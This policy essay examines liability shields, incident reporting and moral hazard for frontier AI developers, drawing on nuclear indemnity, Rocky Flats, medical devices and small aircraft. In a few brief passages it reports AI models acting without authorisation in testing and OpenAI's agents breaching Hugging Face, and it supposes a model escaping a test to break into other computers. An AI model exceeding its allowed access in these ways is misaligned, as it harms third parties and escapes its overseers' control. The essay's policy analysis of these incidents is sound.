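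Much therefore depends on who writes the audit standards. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the administration may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety and security standards. Developers would then help write the standards a court might later judge them by. They know the technology well enough to write good standards, but they have an obvious interest in choosing ones they already meet.

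On 3 December, officials and company leaders agreed on deadlines for the accord's four goals and gave the companies until the end of the month to hire their external auditors, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Companies that missed a deadline would still face no formal penalty.

### Incident reports, from threat to reward

To put the accord into practice, the Trump administration created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. The Force had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and one of its aims was to prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

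Its first public demand nevertheless resembled regulation. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted without authorisation during testing, the Force declared that companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. It added, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Eastland, *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, 2026). Officials called the duty a national security obligation but specified no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan's *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (2026).

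The details came later and were less strict. At the Force's first formal meeting, in mid-October, its members assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, to design a process for reports. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, as Hoefer recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026).

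By November the Force was discussing rewards for companies that reported. It met behind closed doors on the 12th, and accounts of the meeting disagree about whom it wanted to protect. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) repeats the Reuters account, which relied on an administration spokesperson. In that account, the members discussed reporting standards for AI developers and, separately, how banks, energy companies and emergency services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Under this version, only the victims of attacks would get legal protection. *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026) stresses that Reuters described a discussion, not a new rule or protection.

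An unnamed official, cited in *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* on the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026), gave a version more favourable to developers. The official said the Force had urged agencies to cap regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents. The reasoning was that the old thresholds for taking action against companies might be out of date and might discourage them from sharing what they knew.

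The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described the advice more broadly. According to its summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), agencies should give at least 12 months of flexibility to companies that voluntarily report vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. The three accounts are consistent if the advice covered any company that reported, whether it had built the AI model or suffered the attack.

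A presidential memo in December supports this reading. In *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*, the South Korean journalist 정 (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 7 December that the memo would tell agencies to look for ways to limit the liability of people and companies that voluntarily report cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. It would cover incidents that no current law requires them to disclose. An official said that companies would still have to repair the damage and prevent it from happening again. The memo gives agencies 12 months to act, as *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) also reports, whereas the November accounts gave 12 months as the minimum length of the relief. Developers may therefore wait until late 2027 to learn what protection they have.

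The memo builds on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already protects companies that share certain information about cyber threats with each other or with the government. That law was due to expire on 11 December 2026. A memo is weaker than a statute because the President can tell agencies how to use their discretion but cannot abolish a victim's right to sue.

Threats and rewards can both produce more incident reports, but they have opposite effects on how careful developers are. Suppose regulators would fine a developer $100 million for any incident they learned of, and that they discover 30 percent of concealed incidents. Concealing an incident then costs the developer $30 million on average, while reporting it costs $100 million, so the developer stays silent.

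| Policy | Fine if the developer reports | Fine if regulators discover a concealed incident | Expected cost of concealment | What the developer does | Expected fine per incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $100 million | $100 million | $30 million | Conceals | $30 million |
| Reward only | $20 million | $100 million | $30 million | Reports | $20 million |
| Threat only | $100 million | $400 million | $120 million | Reports | $100 million |
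| Both | $50 million | $200 million | $60 million | Reports | $50 million |

The last column shows how much the developer would save in fines by preventing an incident. The reward lowers that figure from $30 million to $20 million, a small case of moral hazard, while the threat more than triples it. Combining a discount for honesty with a heavier fine for concealment gets the developer to report incidents and gives it more reason to prevent them than it had at the start.

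The example leaves out that a heavy fine for every reported incident gives a developer a reason not to look for incidents, since it can only report those it knows about. Companies hit by cyberattacks already behave like this when their lawyers keep an investigator's findings from the engineers. Reports also help other developers fix the same fault, which could outweigh a small loss of care at the company that reports. The relief under discussion would cover only federal agencies' penalties, so the company would still face lawsuits, lost customers and the cost of repairs.

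Between October and December the administration did little about the part of the policy that would keep developers careful. It had never said how it would penalize a company for hiding an incident, and it then began to promise leniency to companies that reported them. Published limits on liability would also end the uncertainty created by the vague October warning. As with the day-care fine, a developer that knows its maximum liability may take less care.

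### The bills before Congress

Some members of Congress want to assign these duties by law. By 4 December 2026 they had made three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had passed, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico obtained and published in October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

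| Proposal | Who checks models | Who can stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | A new federal system of evaluations, with no binding federal safety standards | The government, if the model is dangerous | Stronger state laws remain |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | A new federal system of evaluations | The government, whose approval a developer needs before releasing an advanced model | Stronger state laws remain |
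| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The government, which could also limit how fast capabilities grow | Stronger state laws remain |
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Evaluators who need no licence | The government, if it can show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Federal law overrides some of them |

The proposals differ most over who bears the burden of proof when a model's risk is uncertain. Suppose evaluators find that a model sometimes helps with serious cyberattacks, but cannot tell how often this would happen in practice. The MONITOR Act would let officials withhold approval until the developer had explained the result, whereas Anthropic's draft would require officials to persuade a judge that a catastrophe was imminent, which they probably could not do on this evidence.

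A developer that needs approval has a reason to investigate its own model thoroughly, because an unexplained test result delays its product. If the government has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer may be better off not knowing. But the government would need a capable office to review every advanced model, and the Commerce Department's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year. An overworked office might refuse useful models or approve dangerous ones. Developers could also use approval as an excuse. Even if it wasn't a complete defence in court, a developer would certainly tell a jury that federal officials had cleared the model.

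The SAFE AI Act draft deals with that risk most directly, because it would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If a model escaped from a test and broke into another company's computers, the developer could not defend itself by saying it never instructed the model to do so. The state would do much of the checking, but the developer would still bear the loss, or more of it than it may bear today. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

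The FRONTIER Act would leave more to the developers. They would face no binding federal standard and would have to judge for themselves how much safety was enough, knowing that the government could block the result. Anthropic's draft would require even less of them in some states. The company has said it will rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough", so the leaked version may overstate how much relief Anthropic wants.

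### How far liability can reach

Liability suits a technology that officials do not understand well, because regulators can only write rules against dangers they have anticipated. A developer that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it knows its models better than any outsider. Eastland reports that Bessent and David Sacks, by then a former White House adviser on AI, argue that existing liability law would do more for safety than new rules.

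This works only if the law covers the harm. Lawyers Eastland consulted doubt that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws are strong enough to deal with damage caused by AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. Few precedents show how careful a developer has to be. Customers also shape what an agent does, so they and the developer can blame each other. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, called it "unsettled" whether AI companies have a legal duty to secure their models against contributing to harm.

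That uncertainty has the same effect as a liability shield. In the care model, if a developer would owe $100 billion for a disaster but expects a court to hold it liable only one time in ten, it takes as little care as a developer indemnified for everything above $10 billion. Even if Bessent refuses every request for an exemption, developers keep much of the protection an exemption would have given them. Anyone who wants liability to do what regulation would otherwise do therefore has a reason to support a law that specifies when a developer must pay, as the SAFE AI Act draft would.

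Reporting duties have similar gaps. California requires developers to report certain safety incidents, but state officials said the July 2026 breach of the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* from the research organisation GovAI. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but their rules don't require an independent investigation. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, government evaluators, AI developers, and the companies that the developers' agents had breached.

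Even a perfectly clear law could not make a company pay more than it has. This weakens Bessent's example. No court or plaintiff would remain after an extinction-level event, so an exemption for such an event would not reduce a developer's incentive to prevent it. Liability mainly affects accidents that a company could survive and pay for. It may also help prevent larger ones, because the precautions that keep an agent from breaking into one company's servers may also keep it from doing something far worse. A liability shield would weaken those precautions unless it covered only damage beyond what the developer could pay.

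Bessent's refusal does not rule out a rescue either. He had nothing to lose by refusing when he did, and his refusal does not bind a later administration facing millions of victims and a bankrupt company whose models the armed forces used.

Finally, some duties are beyond any company's power. A developer cannot exempt itself from antitrust law, force a competitor to report an incident, or bind companies in other countries to a common standard. Similarly, the Treasury works with the federal cybersecurity agency to run Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of fixes, because no single bank could do this for all the others. The state can take on work of this kind without relieving a developer of any loss.

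## Did government indemnity make the nuclear industry less careful?

Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has limited what US nuclear companies pay for accidents. For the first 25 years, the government also promised to cover part of the damage from large power reactors. The act also protects the contractors that run laboratories and weapons plants for the Department of Energy. Power companies now mostly insure one another, while the government still pays the contractors' accident bills in full. The contractors are therefore a better test of whether state indemnity makes companies careless, though the power plants are better studied.

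### How the Price-Anderson Act works

In 1957 a reactor owner could buy about $60 million of private liability insurance. Congress added a federal indemnity of $500 million and capped total liability at $560 million. In return, the owner paid a yearly fee of $30 for every thousand kilowatts of heat the reactor could produce, or about $90,000 for a large reactor. Trout notes that a fee based on power output gave owners no reason to be more careful once they had chosen the reactor's size.

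Congress began to replace the federal money in 1975. If damages from any accident exceeded the private insurance, owners would have to pay up to $5 million per reactor into a common pool. Each new reactor enlarged the pool and reduced the federal share. With 80 reactors, the pool could raise $400 million, enough to cover the whole $560 million when added to $160 million of private insurance. The industry reached that point in 1982, and federal indemnity for large power reactors ended.

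| Layer | 1957 | 1987 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $160 million | $500 million |
| Owners' payments after an accident | None | Up to $5 million per reactor | Up to about $166 million per reactor |
| Federal indemnity for large reactors | $500 million | None | None |
| Cap on total liability | $560 million | About $660 million | About $16.3 billion |

The 1987 figures come from *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987), and the latest ones from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Under the current rules, if an accident at one reactor did $10.5 billion of damage to the public, private insurers would pay the first $500 million. The owners of the 95 reactors in the pool would split the other $10 billion equally, at about $105 million per reactor. The company that caused the accident would pay the same per reactor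 as a faultless company, about 1 percent of the damage. It could also spread the payment over more than four years, because the law limits each year's instalment to $24.7 million per reactor.

If the damage exceeds $16.3 billion, Congress decides whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from. No accident has yet exhausted even the private insurance. In exchange for the cap on their liability, owners give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims do not have to prove negligence.

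The nuclear power industry is a weak test of whether state indemnity makes companies less careful. Since 1982, other reactor owners rather than the government have covered most of a company's liability up to the cap, and victims bear the risk above it. Before 1982, every owner had the same federal cover, so there were no uncovered American plants to compare.

Federal indemnity still covers reactors that generate less than 100 megawatts of electricity. Liability for an accident is capped at $560 million, and owners need at most $74 million of private insurance. NuScale has designed a plant with six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Its owner could run all six with one $74 million policy and $486 million of federal indemnity, and would pay nothing into the pool. If companies build such plants, researchers could compare their safety records with those of larger reactors, but would have to account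 for the difference in design.

### What the cap is worth to reactor owners

Economists have tried to estimate what owners would pay each year to insure against damage above the cap. That amount limits how much moral hazard the cap can cause. If the damage would cost an owner $1 million a year on average, even a perfect precaution against it would save only $1 million a year, so full liability would not persuade a profit-seeking company to spend more than that a year on preventing it.

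*Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1990) estimated that the cap on liability was worth $60 million per reactor per year before 1982. Dubin and Rothwell used the premiums for the first $160 million of cover to infer how much damage insurers expected from smaller accidents, and took the probability of the worst case from a Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimate. They fitted a curve to both figures and added up the expected damage above the cap. Amendments in 1988 raised the cap to about $7 billion, which left less damage uncovered, and an expert witness in a Canadian lawsuit later quoted their estimate of the subsidy under the higher cap as $22 million.

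Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in a comment with the same title, found that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance contracts and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. That correction reduces the $22 million to between about $2 million and $6 million.

In *Regulation* (2002), Heyes then called both estimates "at best, unreliable". The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of an accident and reveal them through their prices, but Heyes thought nobody knew the odds. Heyes's own guess at the subsidy spanned a sixtyfold range. Dubin and Rothwell had already noticed in 1987 that the premiums implied a serious accident was at least thirty times as likely as the NRC believed, unless the insurance was extremely expensive to administer. Their later method used both premiums and an NRC probability, so it may have combined two incompatible views of the risk.

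The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) estimated the subsidy from engineering studies instead of premiums. It took accident probabilities from an NRC study of the Surry plant in Virginia, and estimates of injuries and property damage from a study of the Limerick plant near Philadelphia. It valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million, and arrived at a subsidy of about $600,000 per reactor per year. That is inconsistent with another of its published figures, an expectation that an accident causing $500 billion of damage would occur three times in 100 million years, which works out at $15,000 a year. The Office warned readers not to treat its estimate as precise, and calculated that even $6 million a year would add only 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant.

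According to *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, Rothwell later concluded that there had been "no direct subsidy". Rothwell reasoned that without the Act, a power company would buy whatever insurance it could and go bankrupt if the damage exceeded its assets, and victims might receive less than they do from the pool.

This is a good argument about compensation, but it does not settle whether the Act makes companies less careful. Suppose a power company worth $5 billion owns one reactor and causes $16 billion of damage. Without the Act, it would lose all $5 billion. Under the Act, it pays at most $166 million for harm to the public. Equal sharing within the pool therefore reduces the company's own loss far more than the cap does. The subsidy estimates omit this effect because they count only damage above the cap.

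### What owners still had to lose

An owner can also lose its reactor in an accident. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979, this loss was much larger than the harm to the public. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. Dubin and Rothwell put the cost of the clean-up at about $1 billion. The owner, General Public Utilities, also had to arrange $412 million of credit to buy replacement electricity. State regulators barred it from earning a return on the damaged reactor, and on the undamaged one beside it until that reactor restarted in 1985.

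Losses like these give an owner a strong reason to prevent a meltdown, but not a strong enough one for the worst accidents. Heyes accepts that the owner's losses would be enormous, but puts the possible damage to others at $100 billion. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites.

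Insurance also covers part of the owner's own loss. After Three Mile Island, the NRC feared that a company might be unable to pay for a clean-up, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for each site. The rule protects the public from an abandoned reactor, but it also makes a meltdown cheaper for the owner.

Insurers counteract some of this moral hazard through their prices. In the 1980s American Nuclear Insurers, the pool of insurance companies that sells the liability cover, could cut a reactor's premium by up to 20 percent or raise it by up to 30 percent according to its safety record. The average premium was about $800,000, so the difference between the best and worst records was about $400,000 a year. By comparison, the safety equipment the NRC required after Three Mile Island cost several million dollars per plant.

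Payments into the owners' pool do not depend on safety, and Dubin and Rothwell calculated what difference it would make if they did. The NRC had ordered the new equipment without setting a common deadline. A power company could save money by waiting because the equipment was getting cheaper, but it ran a slightly higher risk of an accident in the meantime. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the equipment would lower the yearly probability of an accident from 0.03 percent to 0.027 percent.

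| Maximum payment per reactor | Wait before installation, equal payments | Wait if safer plants pay 30 percent less |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 3.8 years | 3.6 years |
| $65 million | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| $105 million | 3.4 years | 0.5 years |

Raising everyone's payment has little effect, because a company pays mostly for accidents at other companies' reactors, which its own safety equipment cannot prevent. A discount for safer plants gives the company a direct return on that equipment. These results come from calculations that assume a company cannot pass its pool payments on to customers. Congress has since raised the maximum payment to more than thirty times its 1987 level but has kept the payments equal.

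### Inspection by other owners

Equal sharing does give each owner a reason to care about the others' safety. After Three Mile Island, the power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects their plants and spreads good practice among them. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites studies by Rees and by Gudgel that found INPO very effective. When its safety warnings to one power company's managers had no effect, INPO took the unusual step of showing the warnings to the company's board and the NRC, and the chief executive and chief operating officer both lost their jobs.

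Membership in INPO is effectively compulsory. The NRC requires owners to insure against clean-up costs, and only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the power companies, currently sells them this insurance. The mutual requires its members to join INPO. An owner that resented INPO's inspections would therefore need to find another way to meet the NRC's insurance rule before it could leave.

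INPO's contribution to the industry's later safety record is hard to measure because the NRC also tightened its rules after the same accident, and the companies had just seen one of their peers lose a reactor. Trout attributes INPO's success partly to the constant threat of government action, so INPO may have worked because it operated alongside a strong regulator.

### When competitive firms bought the reactors

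A later change in the industry gives better evidence on how owners respond to their own losses. From the late 1990s, power companies with state-regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to firms that competed in wholesale electricity markets. Critics feared that the new owners would be less careful about safety. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors, before and after their sale, with reactors that were not sold.

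Safety appeared to improve at the reactors that changed owners. They had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. The new owners also produced much more electricity from the same reactors. Hausman's explanation is that an unsafe plant has to shut down, and a competitive firm lost large profits when that happened. A regulated company had less to lose because its prices followed its costs.

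The improvement is less certain than the first study suggested. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected several problems in the data on unplanned shutdowns and found a much smaller effect, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019), in *Comment*, responded to their criticisms. The studies leave open whether the sales made reactors safer, but they do not show that the sales reduced safety.

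Neither result tests liability protection directly, because the Price-Anderson cap covered reactors before and after they were sold. The data cover only minor and moderate faults, since meltdowns are too rare to count. Hausman still considers owners' incentives to prevent catastrophes inadequate, because their liability is limited. He says the benefit of competition depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant. That benefit might also disappear at a plant that was already about to close, because the owner would have few future profits to protect.

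### Rocky Flats and the indemnified contractors

The Department of Energy's contractors have much fuller protection than the power companies. The Department may indemnify them for their entire liability for a nuclear accident, which the law limits to $16.6 billion, so taxpayers ultimately pay all of it. The Department also reimburses most of their costs. With few exceptions, no independent regulator licensed or inspected their sites in the twentieth century, which left safety inspection to the same Department that hired and indemnified them.

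The Energy Contractors Price-Anderson Group (2021) told the Department that the potential liability was too great for most contractors to accept without indemnity. That is probably true of large companies with assets to lose. Removing indemnity might have shifted the work to small companies that could not have paid for an accident anyway, so it would not necessarily have led to more careful contractors.

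Rocky Flats, near Denver, made plutonium triggers for nuclear weapons from 1952. *Beyond the Buildings* (Buffer, 2003), a history of the site for the Department, describes the plant's contractors as "protected from most financial risks". On 6 June 1989 the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant, which Rockwell International then ran. They were looking for evidence of illegal storage and disposal of hazardous waste, and took 135 boxes of records (Exchange Monitor, *Groups Want Information on Closure of Rocky Flats Weapons Plant*). The Department suspended nuclear operations and replaced Rockwell with EG&G.

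Rockwell sued the government in September 1989, arguing that its contract required the waste operations that the Justice Department considered illegal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1989). Special Grand Jury 89-2 (1992), which investigated the plant, accused the Department of Energy, Rockwell and EG&G of "an on-going criminal enterprise."

In March 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten counts of breaking environmental laws and agreed to pay $18.5 million, then the second-largest environmental fine in American history. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel of Congress Criticizes Deal With Bomb Plant* reported that a congressional subcommittee considered the deal too lenient. Environmentalists pointed out that the fine was smaller than the bonuses Rockwell had received for running the plant, according to Westword's *Trouble at Plutoniumville*.

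The case fits the theory of moral hazard, but indemnity may have played only a small part in it. The Price-Anderson Act pays for harm to the public from nuclear accidents. Rockwell's crimes concerned waste, and the Act did not shield the company from prosecution. The simplest explanation is that the Department wanted weapons parts, paid bonuses to the company that supplied them, and failed to enforce environmental law at its own plant. A contractor without indemnity would have faced the same pressure.

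Indemnity mattered more to the plant's neighbours, who sued in 1990. In 2016 Rockwell and an earlier contractor, Dow Chemical, settled for $375 million, about twenty times the criminal fine. Courthouse News reported that it was not yet clear how much of this the government would pay. If contractors expect taxpayers to cover such a large settlement, the threat of a lawsuit gives them little reason to protect the neighbours.

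### Fines for companies the state insures

Congress had tried to restore some of the contractors' incentives the year before the raid. The accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl in 1986 had raised doubts about how well the law protected the public. In 1988 Congress made indemnity mandatory for all the Department's contractors that could cause a nuclear accident, and increased the amount. In exchange, it let the Department impose civil penalties on them for breaking nuclear safety rules. An ordinary insurer might use a deductible for the same purpose, but the Department could penalize a dangerous practice before anyone got hurt.

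Congress exempted seven contractors at research laboratories from paying fines, including the University of California, which ran the Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories. The government reimbursed these contractors' costs but paid them no fee, so a fine would have come out of their own assets, and Congress feared they would give up the work. The Department of Energy extended the exemption to all non-profit educational institutions in 1993.

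The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the penalties had started late and covered little. According to its report *DOE's Nuclear Safety Enforcement Program Should Be Strengthened* (1999), the Department had issued final rules in only two of the eleven safety areas it had proposed. The missing areas included staff training, maintenance and the reporting of dangerous events. The Department did not begin enforcement until 1996, and its enforcement office had four investigators for nuclear facilities at 34 sites. By the end of 1998, the Department had assessed $1.8 million in penalties, a third of which it could not collect because the contractors were exempt.

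The Department argued that it could control exempt contractors through their fees, which most had begun to receive by then. GAO found that it rarely did so. In 1998 the University of California received 96 percent of its $6.4 million fee for Livermore, although the Department had assessed $313,125 in penalties for violations there. For the following year the university was due about $1.1 billion to run the laboratory and could lose at most $252,000 for poor performance on health and safety.

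At Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, radioactive tritium leaked into the groundwater that supplied nearby residents. The Department of Energy had consistently rated the contractor's safety performance as good or excellent. Only after the leak did it end the contract, a much heavier penalty than any fine it had imposed.

*Views on Proposed Legislation on Civil Penalties for Nuclear Safety Violations* (Jones 2001) updated these findings for Congress. By February 2001 the Department had assessed more than $5.5 million in penalties, of which it could not collect $1.8 million. The largest uncollectable penalty, $605,000, followed an accident at Los Alamos in which eight workers were exposed to airborne plutonium and five took in detectable amounts. The accident was one of the ten worst of its kind in the United States in over 40 years.

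Jones also testified that the University of California negotiated with the Department to move more of its fee from the performance-based part to the fixed part, because it expected to become liable for penalties under a separate law on security violations. This is direct evidence that a non-profit contractor with full accident indemnity still paid attention to its finances. However, the University responded by protecting its income, and Jones did not say in the testimony whether it also improved security.

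The penalty records are not enough to tell whether the exemption made contractors less careful. Companies that had to pay also broke the rules, and the largest single penalty before 1999 was $165,000, against Babcock & Wilcox, a for-profit contractor in Ohio. Exempt contractors ran different kinds of sites from those that had to pay. The Department also relied largely on contractors to report their own violations, so a careful contractor that reported everything could have received more penalties than a careless one that reported nothing.

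GAO recommended ending the exemption, and Congress did so in 2005. The law now limits a non-profit contractor's penalties to the fee it earns under the contract. Contractors' employees and directors can also face criminal charges if they knowingly and wilfully break nuclear safety rules.

The Department of Energy (2023) takes a more favourable view, and told Congress in a report that indemnity "supports nuclear safety practices and outcomes". That is plausible because, as Jones pointed out, the Department has an insurer's interest in preventing accidents. But it already had that interest when it praised the contractor at Brookhaven and paid almost the full fee at Livermore. The officials who rated the contractors would not have paid for an accident themselves, and the Department also needed the contractors' work.

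### How far the comparison with AI goes

Trout uses the nuclear industry as a model for insuring AI developers. The two industries are similar in that both could cause losses far beyond a company's assets, and neither has had enough disasters for insurers to set prices from past claims. Trout expects insurers to respond as they did with reactors, by pooling their money, studying how accidents could happen and inspecting their customers. Trout also argues that a liability cap need not cause moral hazard if it is well above what a company could pay and the company has to carry insurance up to the cap, because bankruptcy would limit the company's losses before the cap did.

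That argument is much weaker if every developer pays an equal share after an accident, as reactor owners do for damage above $500 million. Sharing losses among five AI developers would weaken the incentive to be careful less than sharing them among 95 reactors does, since the developer at fault would bear a fifth of the loss. But each developer would have to contribute more than $3 billion to match the total that reactor owners can raise, and a flaw common to all five companies' models could cause several disasters at once.

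The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on the company's own losses. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, but an AI model that helps someone attack a hospital still works afterwards. The developer can correct the fault and keep selling the model unless customers or officials object. Reactor owners also need a licence, and Hausman's explanation of why competition might improve safety relies on a regulator that can stop an unsafe plant from earning money. American AI developers do not need a federal licence to release a model.

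Competition would also make peer review harder among AI developers. When the power companies founded INPO, state regulators set their prices, and a company that helped another run its reactor safely did not risk losing customers to that company. An AI developer that let a competitor's engineers inspect its models could reveal methods worth billions of dollars.

Insurers and inspectors would also know less about what to look for in frontier AI than in nuclear power. They can count a reactor's unplanned shutdowns and measure its workers' radiation exposure, even if they cannot be sure how well these figures predict a meltdown. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, but says the sources and likelihood of catastrophic AI risks can seem less clear. An insurer that does not know which precautions work cannot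 offer a reliable discount for taking them.

The weapons contractors are a closer parallel for AI developers that work directly for the state. If the government turned a failed developer into a national laboratory, or paid a company's costs to train military models and indemnified it for accidents, the government would have an insurer's reason to demand care. But it would also be the customer waiting for the model, as the Department of Energy was for the weapons parts made at Rocky Flats.

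## What happened when other industries were shielded from liability or losses?

Medical devices, small aircraft and German banks give researchers better comparisons than nuclear reactors do. In each industry, an outside decision suddenly changed who would pay for losses, while similar products or companies stayed under their old rules.

### Medical devices with federal approval

In the United States, makers of the riskiest medical devices must get Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approval before selling them. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a case about a catheter that burst in a patient's artery, the Supreme Court held 8–1 that this approval protects the maker from many lawsuits. The Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc* explains that patients can no longer sue under state law over negligent design, testing or labelling if their claim would impose requirements "different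 from, or in addition to" the FDA's. They can still sue a maker that broke the FDA's requirements.

Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, used the ruling to test whether device makers respond to such protection. If fear of lawsuits had been holding companies back, the ruling should have had the largest effect on the devices most likely to injure someone. They therefore compared approvals in high-risk and low-risk product categories before and after 2008, and found that approvals rose more in the high-risk ones. Physicians also changed how they used devices, as they might if some of the liability had moved from the makers to them.

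Companies evidently noticed the shield, but the study does not show that they took less care over each device. Suppose a new heart device would earn its maker $40 million before lawsuits and lead to $50 million in damages. The company would sell it only if protected from liability, and patients would then bear the $50 million of harm. They would be better off if the device were worth $80 million to them after they had paid for it, but worse off if it were worth only $20 million. Approvals would rise by one in both cases, so the increase does not show whether patients benefited. The comparison is also reliable only if nothing else favoured high-risk devices after 2008, such as a technical advance or a change in the FDA's own standards.

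The ruling matters for AI mainly because it turned a government review into a liability shield. The Court relied on a clause in a 1976 law that overrides state requirements for devices. If Congress created a federal approval process for AI and overrode state requirements that went further, it could shield developers in the same way without voting on a liability exemption. Anthropic's leaked draft, unlike the three main proposals before Congress, would override some state laws.

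The value of this kind of liability shield depends on the quality of the review behind it. The FDA can block the sale of a medical device until the company has run clinical trials. An AI developer that gained the same protection by passing the voluntary federal cyber tests could escape liability for a biological danger that nobody had tested for.

### Small aircraft and their owners

By the early 1990s, lawsuits had helped drive the leading American makers of small aircraft out of the business. The average small plane was more than 24 years old, and crash victims could sue a maker over any plane it had ever built. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which ended the makers' liability for most accidents in planes more than 18 years old with fewer than 20 seats.

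A liability shield normally changes the behaviour of both makers and users, so the two effects are hard to separate. In this case the makers could do little, because they had designed and sold the affected planes at least 18 years earlier. Any change in safety had to come mainly from owners and pilots. For them, losing the prospect of compensation from the maker was like having an insurance policy cancelled. Under moral hazard theory, they should have become more careful.

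*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012) found that ending aircraft makers' liability made accidents less likely. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6 percent as a result, according to Tabarrok's blog post about the article, *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

An earlier version of the study, Helland and Tabarrok (2008), estimated the fall at 11.2 percent. It followed a sample of 20,000 planes from 1982 to 2003 and compared planes over 18 years old with younger ones, before and after the law, controlling for model, year of manufacture and age. The average plane had a 0.74 percent chance of an accident each year, and the law cut this by about 0.08 percentage points.

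Two further tests support the result. Helland and Tabarrok found that among planes that turned 18 after the law passed, accident risk fell by 11.6 percent when the planes lost their cover. They also repeated the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987. If planes became safer at around 18 for some other reason, this test should have shown a similar fall, but it showed none.

Owners and pilots changed their habits. The share of planes in active use fell by about 5 percent, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by about two-thirds from a low starting point. Precautions were harder to measure, because officials recorded them only for planes that had crashed, and careful pilots crash less often. Helland and Tabarrok therefore looked at accidents that investigators blamed entirely on the weather, since precautions should have had little effect on who crashed in those cases.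 Among these pilots, the share of recorded precautions, such as a recent inspection or a filed flight plan, rose by about 10 percent, compared with only about 1 percent among all crashed planes.

The size of the effect is less certain than a figure like 13.6 percent suggests. In the 2008 version, it ranged from 10 to 19 percent depending on how the statistical model related risk to a plane's age. A simpler comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes gave 15 percent, but chance could explain that result. The figures on night flying and active planes included data from only two years after the law.

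It is also unclear how much the law reduced serious accidents. In the 2008 version, almost the whole fall in accidents came from minor ones, which made up only 12 percent of the total. This would mean that minor accidents nearly disappeared, which Helland and Tabarrok thought implausible. Major accidents did not change significantly. Their estimate that the law saved about 58 lives a year assumes that fatal accidents fell as fast as the others. In his summary of the published article, Tabarrok reports that major accidents not involving mechanical failure also declined. Pilots already have an overwhelming reason to avoid fatal crashes, so compensation might matter more for minor accidents.

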